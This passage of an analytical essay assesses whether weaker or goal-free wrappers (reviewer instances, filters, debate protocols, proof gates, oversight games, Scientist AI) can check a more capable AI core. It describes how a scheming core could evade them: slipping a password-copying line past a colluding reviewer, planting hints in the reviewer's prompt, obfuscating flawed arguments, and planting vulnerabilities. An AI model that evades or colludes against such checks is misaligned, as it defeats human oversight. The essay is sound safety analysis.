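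They claim that the model has no incentive to mislead, and also that it cannot pursue a long scheme in secret. The agent's designers don't update the network while the agent runs, so the model would have to store its scheme in the memory file, where people could read it. This is a good argument against schemes that depend on notes, but a model with a stable hidden preference may not need notes, because the same network writes every plan and can tilt each one slightly toward that preference. The argument also fails if developers let the network learn during use.

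A second objection comes from Turpin and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning in support of an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not much worried, because they saw no reason for an agent's prompts to contain such hints, and because GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar prompts on it. But their trial is weak evidence about other models, and their first reply doesn't apply to a reviewer, because the planner writes part of the reviewer's prompt and could put a hint there. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* notes in a footnote that a plan could sway its reviewer if it included a claim to be very safe and beneficial.

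Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having an older model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for danger, and stopping the agent whenever a plan fails this check. People may have better reasons to trust the older model, but sooner or later it won't understand the plans. Herd's reviewer can understand the plans because it is the same model as the planner, so it may also have the same faults.

A commenter on Herd's post doubted that language could convey everything a reviewer needs. A powerful model may have intuitions about economies or people that affect its plans but that it can't put into words. It could then justify a plan sincerely, and as completely as it is able to, and still leave out something the reviewer needs.

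### Harnesses that outsiders can build

The designs so far are mostly advice to whoever builds the agent. In May 2026, Josh H argued on LessWrong that people outside the AI laboratories should take up this work, under the name "userland alignment". The term comes from operating systems such as Linux, where the kernel is the protected centre and userland is everything that runs on top of it. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are like the kernel because they are expensive to produce and only the laboratories control them, whereas anyone can write a harness.

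According to Josh H, behaviour emerges from the model, the harness, the starting prompt and the environment together. The same model can act well in one system and badly in another, so it is a mistake to call a model aligned or misaligned on its own. Josh H hopes that when a really dangerous model appears, a harness that steers it toward safety will already be in wide use. This work is meant to complement work on aligning models, which Josh H allows may be more important.

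This seems right about the current generation of models, whose behaviour depends heavily on context. But anyone can remove a harness as well as write one. The commenter who wanted reviewers to read textbooks also worried that if developers leave a very powerful model without ethical training and rely on the agent around it, the model may leak and somebody can then build a dangerous agent from it. A wrapper protects only against systems that use it, while training the model helps at least somewhat in every harness.

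### Honest mistakes and false reports

How much these wrappers gain by asking the core depends on what is wrong with the core. Suppose it is honest but careless, and planned the deletion with a focus on free space, without considering the contracts. If a review asks a fresh instance directly about the worst side effect, the instance may well bring up the contracts, because the model already had the knowledge that companies have to keep them.

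Even an honest core may review badly. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* describes work by Liu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models often repeated the same error when they criticised their own answers. A modest amount of training in criticism led to large gains on difficult mathematics. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models were often worse than other models at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a confident answer, and a script that reads only the final risk rating would miss that doubt. Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that had helped most on a task, which improved results a lot in some cases and made them worse almost as often.

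Review can also help with some deliberately harmful plans. Herd worries that a model playing a helpful character may slip into playing a villain during a long conversation, since stories are full of villains who pretend to be good at first. Because this problem lies in the conversation's history, a fresh instance that starts without that history has a reasonable chance of objecting to the villain's plan.

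If training has given the network itself a hidden goal, however, every fresh instance has that goal. The planner writes the script with the line that copies a password, and the reviewer recognises the line's purpose and puts the risk at 1 percent. The two don't have to exchange a secret message, because the reviewer can infer everything it needs from the plan. Averaging ten ratings doesn't help if all ten are false. Herd argues that a harmful instance would have to outsmart a whole system of other instances, but this assumes that the others are trying to catch it.

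Herd suggests mixing different language models, which makes it harder for them to cooperate in this way. A reviewer from another developer probably won't have the same hidden goal. But somebody has to make sure that the reviewer understands the plan and reports honestly, which is another alignment problem.

The script therefore avoids the weak-wrapper branch only if the core, or whichever model reviews its plans, judges them truthfully. This returns part of the burden of alignment to the core, though it may well be a smaller part, because judging truthfully requires less than having good values. A core that doesn't care whether the contracts survive is still a good reviewer if it reports that the plan will destroy them.

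Developers can test for this by planting harmful plans among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewer reports. One of Herd's commenters was enthusiastic about the idea because developers could test an agent's "ethics module" separately as often as they liked. But developers can only plant plans whose harm they already understand, and a core that misreports selectively could be truthful about all of those. The test therefore gives the least assurance about plans that people can't judge for themselves, which are the ones the dilemma is about.

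## Mathematical results on whether a weaker wrapper can judge a stronger model

If the model and the wrapper fit its assumptions, a mathematical proof can cover every plan, which a test with planted plans cannot do. Some proofs show that a weaker wrapper must fail on certain models, and others show that a weak judge can reliably check a far stronger system.

### Models that no outside filter can screen

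*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives one set of negative results, about filters that can read a model's input or output but not its internals. Developers can query the model while they train the filter. In use, the filter has to let ordinary requests through.

Their main theorem is about filters on the input. For any source of varied, innocent requests, there is a model and a source of harmful requests for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that someone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers in parallel. Cryptographers have candidate puzzles, but their security rests on unproven assumptions. A model that runs for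 long enough can open the puzzle and follow the request inside, but a much faster filter can't detect the puzzle.

Giving the filter more time doesn't always help. If the model shares a secret key with the person making the harmful request, or has a public key the person can use, every filter that runs in polynomial time fails. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, the usual mathematical stand-in for a practical program. The theorems for these two cases need only the assumptions behind ordinary encryption, but they describe a model that cooperates with its attacker.

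A filter on the output has more information, because it receives both the request and the answer. Even so, for every model there is a second one, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This is true even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

The words "by some standard" matter because, as Ball and colleagues point out, an output filter is trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that Ball and colleagues therefore separate the standard of harm from the filter, since a filter that could compute the standard would already work. In the proof, working out whether an answer is harmful takes exponentially more time than producing it.

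It isn't clear how much real harm is like this. A program can often find out what a script does by running it on a copy of the system. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A patient reader could presumably spot that recommendation. A plan that changes rents across a whole city is a better candidate, since nobody can test it on a copy of the city first.

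Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The Ethereum weakness was already in software that people used, however, whereas somebody would have to build a model like the ones in the proofs, or training would have to produce one by accident. The theorems also rule out only a guarantee that covers every model, so a filter could still work well on a particular one. The theorems therefore give only limited support to the paper's broader conclusion that nobody can separate an aligned AI system's intelligence from its judgement.

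The main theorem assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption with an argument close to the strong-wrapper branch, asking how anyone would align a filter as powerful as the model. They raise a related objection to Scientist AI, a proposed overseer with great understanding and no goals.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The positive results rely on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions to reach 83, but checking them takes one multiplication. The gap is enormous for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any reasonable time. On a task like this, a wrapper can leave the search to the core without trusting it,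 because a wrong answer fails the check.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Many safety questions instead require a proof that something never happens. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers systems that might leak a secret string. Anyone who finds a prompt that leaks the string can prove it by running the prompt and comparing the output with the string. Showing that no prompt up to a given length leaks it can be as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Nobody knows how to give short proofs of that in general, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is possible. A wrapper that certifies a script as harmless also has to rule out every failure.

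### What a weak judge can decide by watching a debate

Debate gives the judge some help with claims that are too large to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns arguing, and a human decides who wins.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,000. The first debater, Alice, answers 170, but the correct answer is 168. She has to say how many of the 170 lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those two counts must be false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a false one, Alice has to divide that half again, and they repeat this until, after about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count it came from, and then checks whether the final number is prime.

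With perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who checks a single proof can decide only questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class. If the theorem carried over to real wrappers, the judge's share of *R(c)* would stay constant however capable the core became.

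The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and want to win. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies, and say that only experiments can settle whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting. The wrapper also needs a second debater about as capable as the core. Under the theorem's assumptions, an honest opponent can always expose a lie, but nothing guarantees that a real opponent will try. If Bob is a copy of the core with the same hidden goal, both may prefer to let a harmful plan through. Irving and colleagues want to train the debaters against each other so that each learns to win, which makes debate more a way of aligning the core than a wrapper around an unaligned one.

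*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a single faulty step. For a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps. Most of those bits identify the step to check. This is very little oversight, but each step is a simple logical operation with a definite answer. Nobody has shown that a judgement about whether a rent increase is fair breaks down into such steps. The definition also allows all-powerful debaters, as in the original proposal.

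### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of her ten claims is false, but neither can find out which. Bob has to guess a range, and Alice splits it again. He will almost certainly lose, although he knows she is lying. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also appeared in early experiments with debate.

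The same thing can happen when developers want to stop a system from leaking a secret. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* includes the problem of finding a modification that preserves certain harmless outputs and stops leaks on every prompt. In a debate, Alice proposes a modification, and Bob looks for a prompt that still leaks. With unlimited computation, Bob would find such a prompt if one existed, but a real Bob might search for years and miss it.

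*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The judge doesn't have to read the full argument, but the debaters have to write it out in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

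*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that avoids writing out the whole argument by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to identify a part where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can't noticeably improve on those estimates, so hiding the flaw gains her very little.

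This protection also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. She is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts change the conclusion only slightly. If every breakdown she can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Such theorems also need careful checking. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake.

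*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, whereas the earlier result held only on average. Bob now either shows that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a part to debate further.

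To see what "too sensitive" means, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, when in fact most don't. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding a false one by checking one at random. But if she says that exactly 50 do, there may be only one false claim, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

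With three levels of claims like the first one, a single debate has at least a one in 64 chance of exposing a lie. About 300 debates would catch a lying Alice 99 percent of the time, whereas a judge who went through everything would have to check almost a million papers. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers to its queries.

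Stability is a hard requirement to meet when arguing that something is safe. A script of 5,000 lines is harmless only if none of its lines does harm, so a single error in a line-by-line argument overturns the conclusion. In an ordinary debate, Bob can win by pointing to the line that copies a password. Under the newer rules, Alice loses if she argues line by line, even if the script is harmless. She would need overlapping evidence, such as a large set of tests that would still be convincing if a few of them were wrong.

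### Proof certificates and small gatekeepers

A gating wrapper could also require the core to prove that each action is safe. A small program checks the proof before the wrapper allows the action, so the core can be highly capable without having to be trusted. Researchers working on "guaranteed safe AI" pursue versions of this idea. It needs a model of what actions do to the world and a formal specification of harm, which is a definition exact enough for a program to apply.

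Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust*, a self-published study, shows such a gate working in a very small world. Two robots move around a nine-cell warehouse and must never share a cell, enter a hazardous one or run out of battery. For each move, the agent submits a certificate containing the state it expects to result and a claim that this state is safe. A 31-line checker computes the resulting state itself, compares it with the certificate and applies the three rules.

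The warehouse has only 96 reachable states and 1,176 possible transitions between them, so the study could check every transition, which gives more assurance than any statistical test could. The gate blocked all 672 unsafe transitions and allowed all 504 safe ones, even when the agent lied about safety. Each check took less than a millionth of a second.

But the certificate adds little here, because the checker computes the result of each move itself and could do its job without the agent's claim. A real certificate would have to help with actions whose effects the checker can't work out alone. The study acknowledges that larger systems need other methods of verification, and that it doesn't include a machine-checked proof of the checker.

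Outside toy worlds, the larger obstacle is writing the specification. A program can check the rule "Never delete a file on the retention schedule unless a verified copy exists", but "Never delete anything the company might need" is too vague to check. A proof that an action satisfies the first rule doesn't protect a contract that somebody left off the schedule.

With the right rule, though, even a tiny gate can prevent a harm that builds up over many actions. Tesseract Academy also tested a simulated orchard where apples grow back only if others remain nearby. Four greedy agents killed all 36 cells within 200 steps. A gate that forbade picking the last apple in a patch kept every cell alive, without any information about why the agents were greedy.

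### Limiting how freely the agent acts

Another approach usually leaves the core's actions unchanged but controls when it acts without permission. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) puts a small control layer around the core without retraining it. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

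Their main theorem gives conditions under which that willingness is reliable, meaning that if the agent benefits from acting alone in some situation, the human cannot be worse off as a result. First, the two must be playing a Markov potential game, in which one shared quantity measures the gain whenever either player alone changes its behaviour. Second, apart from this shared quantity, the human must lose nothing when the agent stops asking. The second condition might fail if a manager learns about the file store from the agent's questions.

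The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the agent and the human the same reward. This makes the theorem almost trivial, because anything that benefits one benefits the other, and it assumes much of what alignment is supposed to achieve. Still, only the layer that decides when to ask has to learn this reward, so nobody has to align the core. Somebody must specify which actions are unsafe, however, because the reward penalises them along with asking and overseeing.

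Small differences in values can weaken the guarantee considerably. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to *κ* per step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by *γ*, the human may lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the agent prefers to act alone. With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 40 points. For comparison, the penalty for an unsafe move in one of the paper's simulations is 50.

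Overman and Bayati also trained language models to play this game in simulated tasks with tools. The agent learned to ask at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. Because a second language model played the human, the result shows that two trained models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't show that the agent would defer in the same way to a tired human manager.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask. The core proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. The options always include a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every option, and the wrapper adds up how much their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback. It multiplies this total by a number *λ*, subtracts the result from the core's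 rating and picks the action with the highest remaining score. A higher *λ* makes the wrapper more cautious.

After each action, the wrapper changes *λ* by *η*(*ℓ* − *α*), where *ℓ* is the harm it observed, *α* is the target rate of harm and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If *ℓ* is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and the target is 5 percent, one harmful action raises *λ* as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In the long run, the average rate of observed harm can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. This holds even when the overseers are poor judges, as long as their scores distinguish every other action from the fallback, because a high enough *λ* then forces the wrapper to choose the fallback. With poor overseers, the wrapper has to be more cautious to reach the same target.

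The guarantee requires a harmless fallback and someone to observe harm when it occurs. The method tolerates some noise or delay in these observations, but it counts unnoticed harm as a harmless action, which makes the wrapper more permissive. It therefore doesn't protect against actions whose effects people can't judge, which are the ones in the dilemma's first premise. The guarantee also limits only the average rate of harm. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day under a 1 percent target can do harm 100 times a day, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

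### What abstention costs

Overman and Bayati tested this method on 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough solution, a moderate one, and a minimal one as the fallback. About half of the thorough solutions came from an agent instructed to insert a security vulnerability. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems.

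| Rule for choosing a solution | Problems solved | Vulnerable solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 36 | 0 |
| Target of 1% | 39 | 4 |
| Target of 5% | 43 | 15 |
| Target of 10% | 46 | 29 |
| Target of 25% | 59 | 63 |
| No oversight | 87 | 165 |

A problem counts as solved if its solution passes the project's tests, so some solved problems may have vulnerable solutions. The wrapper closely met its targets, but the trade-off was unattractive. Moving from the fallback to the 5 percent target solved seven more problems but let through 15 vulnerable solutions. Complete safety meant giving up 51 of the 87 problems that the agent solved without oversight. A better judge could have accepted the clean thorough solutions and, for the other problems, used the moderate solutions, which never contained a planted vulnerability.

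Caution reduced performance much less in one of the text-based games that Overman and Bayati used to test ethical choices. With a 15 percent target, ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent while the agent scored about as well as before. Abstaining lowers performance little when the most useful action is usually harmless. In the software test, the most useful option was also the one most likely to contain a vulnerability, which is closer to the situation in the dilemma.

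### Which tasks a weaker wrapper can judge

A weaker wrapper can judge a stronger model on a task when a correct answer can be checked quickly, as in factoring, or when exact rules define harm and a program can compute what an action will do. The file store largely meets the second condition, because a simple gate can compare each delete command with the retention schedule, and people can improve the schedule separately. When harm is frequent, visible and reversible, and doing nothing is safe, a wrapper can also learn from its mistakes how cautious to be.

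The long script with the password line is a harder case. If a capable opponent looks for the line and finds it, a weak judge can confirm what the line does. If the core has hidden the harm so well that no practical search can find it, the judge must either reject the script or risk approving it. Rejecting scripts is acceptable as long as the company can manage without them.

A weaker wrapper cannot yet judge rent increases, because the damage may take years to appear, no single increase causes it, and leaving every rent unchanged could also do harm. A city could limit the total yearly rise across a district, and a gate as simple as the one in the orchard could enforce that limit. But somebody would first have to understand the housing market well enough to choose it.

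## The case for a highly capable wrapper that has no goals

A wrapper that understood the housing market well enough to stop the rent spiral would be very capable, and according to the strong-wrapper branch, somebody would then have to align it. The most developed answer is a wrapper with great understanding and no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called Scientist AI, to be used as a research tool and as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a deep learning pioneer and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later presented a formal safety case, an argument that the system would be safe under stated assumptions.

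The 2025 Scientist AI proposal claims that an AI system can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can act only by answering questions with probabilities. In this sense, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is therefore not an example of ability without goals, since it prefers winning.

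Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two parts of current training. Language models learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals such as staying alive. Developers then reward the models for answers that please human raters, which teaches the models to influence those raters. They designed Scientist AI to remove both sources.

### Recording who said what

Before training, the developers would turn each piece of text into a record of who said it, where and when. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The developers would record that the society wrote this and leave open whether it is true. They would enter only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as plain facts.

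The central component, the predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. To learn from a record that someone claimed x, it has to model why they claimed it, and its training requires it to include the truth of x as one possible explanation.

Suppose a storage company's brochure promises that its disks never lose files. A language model that had learned to imitate the brochure would repeat the promise, whereas a predictor would estimate how likely it is to be true. With invented figures, say the company had a 95 percent chance of printing the promise if it were true and an 80 percent chance if it were false. A predictor that started at 50 percent should move only to about 54 percent, because the company would probably have made the claim anyway. Suppose an independent auditor then makes the same claim, and had a 90 percent chance of doing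 so if it were true but a 10 percent chance if it were false. The estimate should then rise to about 91 percent.

The target of the training is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, you start with a very broad range of theories, give shorter ones more weight, and reweight each theory by how well it predicts the records. The answer to a question is the weighted average over all the theories. If two theories of the housing market fit the records equally well, and one gives a rent increase no chance of causing harm while the other gives it a 20 percent chance, the answer is 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training often settles on one of several equally good explanations, which here might produce a confident answer of zero.

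Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the predictor is a neural network that approximates it. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates statements that might help answer a question. People can read these statements, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor could still be dangerous if it learned to make its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

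The safety case therefore requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. The records stay fixed during training. Developers can't choose between saved versions of the predictor by checking which made better forecasts after release, because that could favour a version that had influenced events. They may add those events to the records for a later predictor, as ordinary observations.

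The predictor can still forecast what an answer would cause, because it treats the answer's release as one more event in the world. This matters when a forecast affects its own accuracy. For example, people might withdraw their money from a bank if they read that it has a 90 percent chance of failing, and leave it if they read 5 percent, so either forecast would be right if published. Under the design, the scaffold, not the predictor, chooses between them, following explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

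The safety case also defines consequence-invariance mathematically, using symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should not affect the training. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast of "up" makes an upward step more likely. A predictor with a hidden preference for 5 could steer the number there by forecasting "up" below 5 and "down" above it. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it would have to steer just as strongly toward −5. But the definition still allows steering toward 0, since 0 is its own mirror image. The definition rules out a preference only if the world contains a suitable symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how often it does.

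### The guardrail rule

The guardrail asks the predictor how likely a designated harm is if the scaffold releases an answer, and how likely it is if the scaffold withholds it. The same rule can gate an agent's actions. If *p* is the probability of harm, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The rule blocks the answer or action when

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ *α*

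where *α* is a threshold set by the designers. The table applies an illustrative threshold of 2.3, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of harm by about ten. The harm might be that a company permanently loses a record it must keep.

| Harm if the action runs | Harm if it is blocked | Excess log-odds | Decision | Extra harm per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 | blocked | 99 |
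| 2% | 1% | 0.7 | allowed | 10,000 |
| 30% | 5% | 2.1 | allowed | 250,000 |

The rule blocks the action that adds the least harm and allows the other two. It measures how much the action raises the odds of harm relative to the odds without it, so it is strict when the background risk is tiny and lenient when that risk is already high. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that answering will lead to harm, and the scaffold withholds the answer. At a threshold of 2.3, the rule would block the answer only if the risk without it were below about 4 percent.

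The 2025 proposal had a simpler rule, which withheld an answer whenever the probability of harm exceeded a fixed limit. That rule would stop the 30 percent case, but when the probability is already above the limit, it would also stop actions that reduce the danger. Designers could combine the two rules and block an action if it adds too much to either the odds or the probability.

Small increases also add up. If seven actions in a row each double the odds of harm, the rule allows every one of them, and a risk of 1 percent becomes about 56 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they set a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggest dividing it among the individual releases. If the total limit were 2.3 in log-odds, which is a tenfold increase in the odds, and the system had to release 100 answers, each could raise the odds by only about 2.3 percent. They have not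 worked out how to divide the limit in general. In their safety argument, they assume that a perfectly honest predictor with this guardrail would stay within the total. A wrapper that approves rents one increase at a time has the same difficulty, because it can approve every increase while the total grows too large.

Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They don't think they need a perfect one, because nobody trains the predictor to satisfy it. That is a good answer for the predictor, but a capable agent behind the guardrail may search for harmful actions that the definition doesn't cover. The Bayesian average provides some protection, because an action that is harmful under one plausible reading of the definition gets a higher estimate of harm.

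### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could approve whatever served that goal. The safety case is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the odds of the designated harm by more than the total limit.

In this argument, all possible predictors fall into bands by how far their answers are from the honest posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. Then the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* at every point in training. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

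The proof takes only a few lines, and all the difficulty lies in showing that *C* × *R* is small. Bengio and colleagues rely on three assumptions:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones, so a predictor can't cause it by chance.
- Before training, very few predictors make errors in the right pattern, even among those that are equally inaccurate overall.
- Training doesn't favour the pattern, because it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

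Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how few predictors would make all the errors needed to cause harm. For the chatbot to harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

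But the number is so small because it assumes the errors are independent. One simple rule inside the network, such as "rate this chatbot's messages as safe", would produce all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter, because the resulting pattern would still be rare among predictors that are equally far from the honest posterior. This is true if you count every possible pattern of answers equally, but neural networks tend to find simple rules more easily than arbitrary patterns, so a simple harmful rule could be far more common than the count suggests. The safety case includes a term for this kind of distortion, and concedes that harmful errors could be much less rare if they lie in directions that barely worsen performance on the training objective.

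Another problem is that nobody can measure *R* in the bands that matter most, which contain accurate predictors. A randomly initialised network is practically never accurate, so sampling untrained networks reveals almost nothing about them. According to the safety case, neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice.

The first assumption also excludes an important case for wrappers, in which a scheming core does the planning and the guardrail's errors don't have to form a pattern. If the core writes a script that copies a password, the guardrail may need to make only one mistake for the script to get through. The predictor could make that mistake without any hidden goal, and the argument from rare coordination barely applies to it.

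The safety case includes a weaker result for readers who don't accept the second and third assumptions. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior with its guardrail is safe. This result doesn't specify how much computing power is enough, or cover the predictors that developers would have before reaching that amount.

### What the safety case leaves out

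LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The full safety case also excludes manipulated questions, training data chosen to cause harm, and interactions between several predictors.

The exclusion of honest mistakes matters a great deal for the weak-wrapper branch. The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the risk estimated under the honest posterior, which may differ from the real risk. If the records contain too little about housing markets to reveal the rent spiral, a predictor that approves every increase counts as safe. The argument is that the wrapper won't lie about the spiral, but it may still fail to detect it.

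There is also no finished method for recording who said what. The safety case specifies what the method must achieve but provides no algorithm. Somebody would have to convert a vast amount of text, and systematic errors in the conversion could teach the predictor to treat claims as facts. The safety case also assumes that a statement written as a plain fact will keep its ordinary meaning in areas where the records contain almost nothing but claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain many claims by different people, but they say experiments must check it.

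The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, since that would bring in the imitation the design is meant to avoid. However, the short-term guardrail in the 2025 proposal would be a fine-tuned version of such a model. This is much more practical, but the formal argument doesn't apply to it, so a company that installs it would need separate evidence that the guardrail is honest.

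The 2026 safety case reports no experiments of its own but proposes several. Researchers could phrase a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the predictor treats the two differently. They could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers might also learn something by training an existing language model further with the new objective and comparing its honesty with the original's.

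The approach is also unproven at scale. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had used the relevant methods to generate theories only in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

### Whether prediction can stay free of goals

One reason for doubt is that a system built to predict well might acquire predicting well as a goal. It could then try to make the world more predictable, or gather resources to improve its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues reply that training only rewards agreement with the posterior for a fixed set of records, so the predictor would earn no extra reward by changing the world. This is a strong reply to the claim that training would directly reward such behaviour.

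It is less convincing against cousin_it's worry about mesa-optimizers, which can arise without a direct reward. Predicting the answer to a hard question may involve choosing which theories to examine, breaking the problem into parts and giving up on unpromising ideas. A network that does this well has learned some kind of search, and nobody knows whether the search would stay confined to finding answers. According to the safety case, a hidden optimizer would either show up in the Explainer's written statements or have to produce a rare pattern of errors. But the network could hold beliefs that never appear as statements, as the safety case acknowledges, so the argument again depends on the rarity assumption.

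Another worry is that the posterior might favour a theory in which some hidden agent produced the records and has plans for the future. Bengio and colleagues answer that modelling an agent is different from being one. If the predictor's theory included a malicious agent, it would also predict the agent's harmful acts, and the guardrail would become more cautious. This is plausible if the theory describes the agent's plans correctly, but a theory could predict the past very well and still be wrong about what the agent does next.

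Some useful work, such as running experiments or deciding what to look up, seems to require goals. In the safety case, the scaffold does this work, and people can read its goals in the code. A trained component may choose which tools to use, provided that its success is judged by better predictions and not by some effect on the world. According to the 2025 proposal, a user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. A scaffold can produce optimisation that its parts lack, and the safety case doesn't cover this.

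Prediction without goals is possible in principle, since the honest posterior is a mathematical object that has no preferences about outcomes. It is uncertain whether a trained network can approximate that posterior well enough to judge a superhuman agent. The design removes the most obvious pressures toward goals, which should make them less likely than in a system trained to please people or complete tasks, but no one has yet shown how much less likely.

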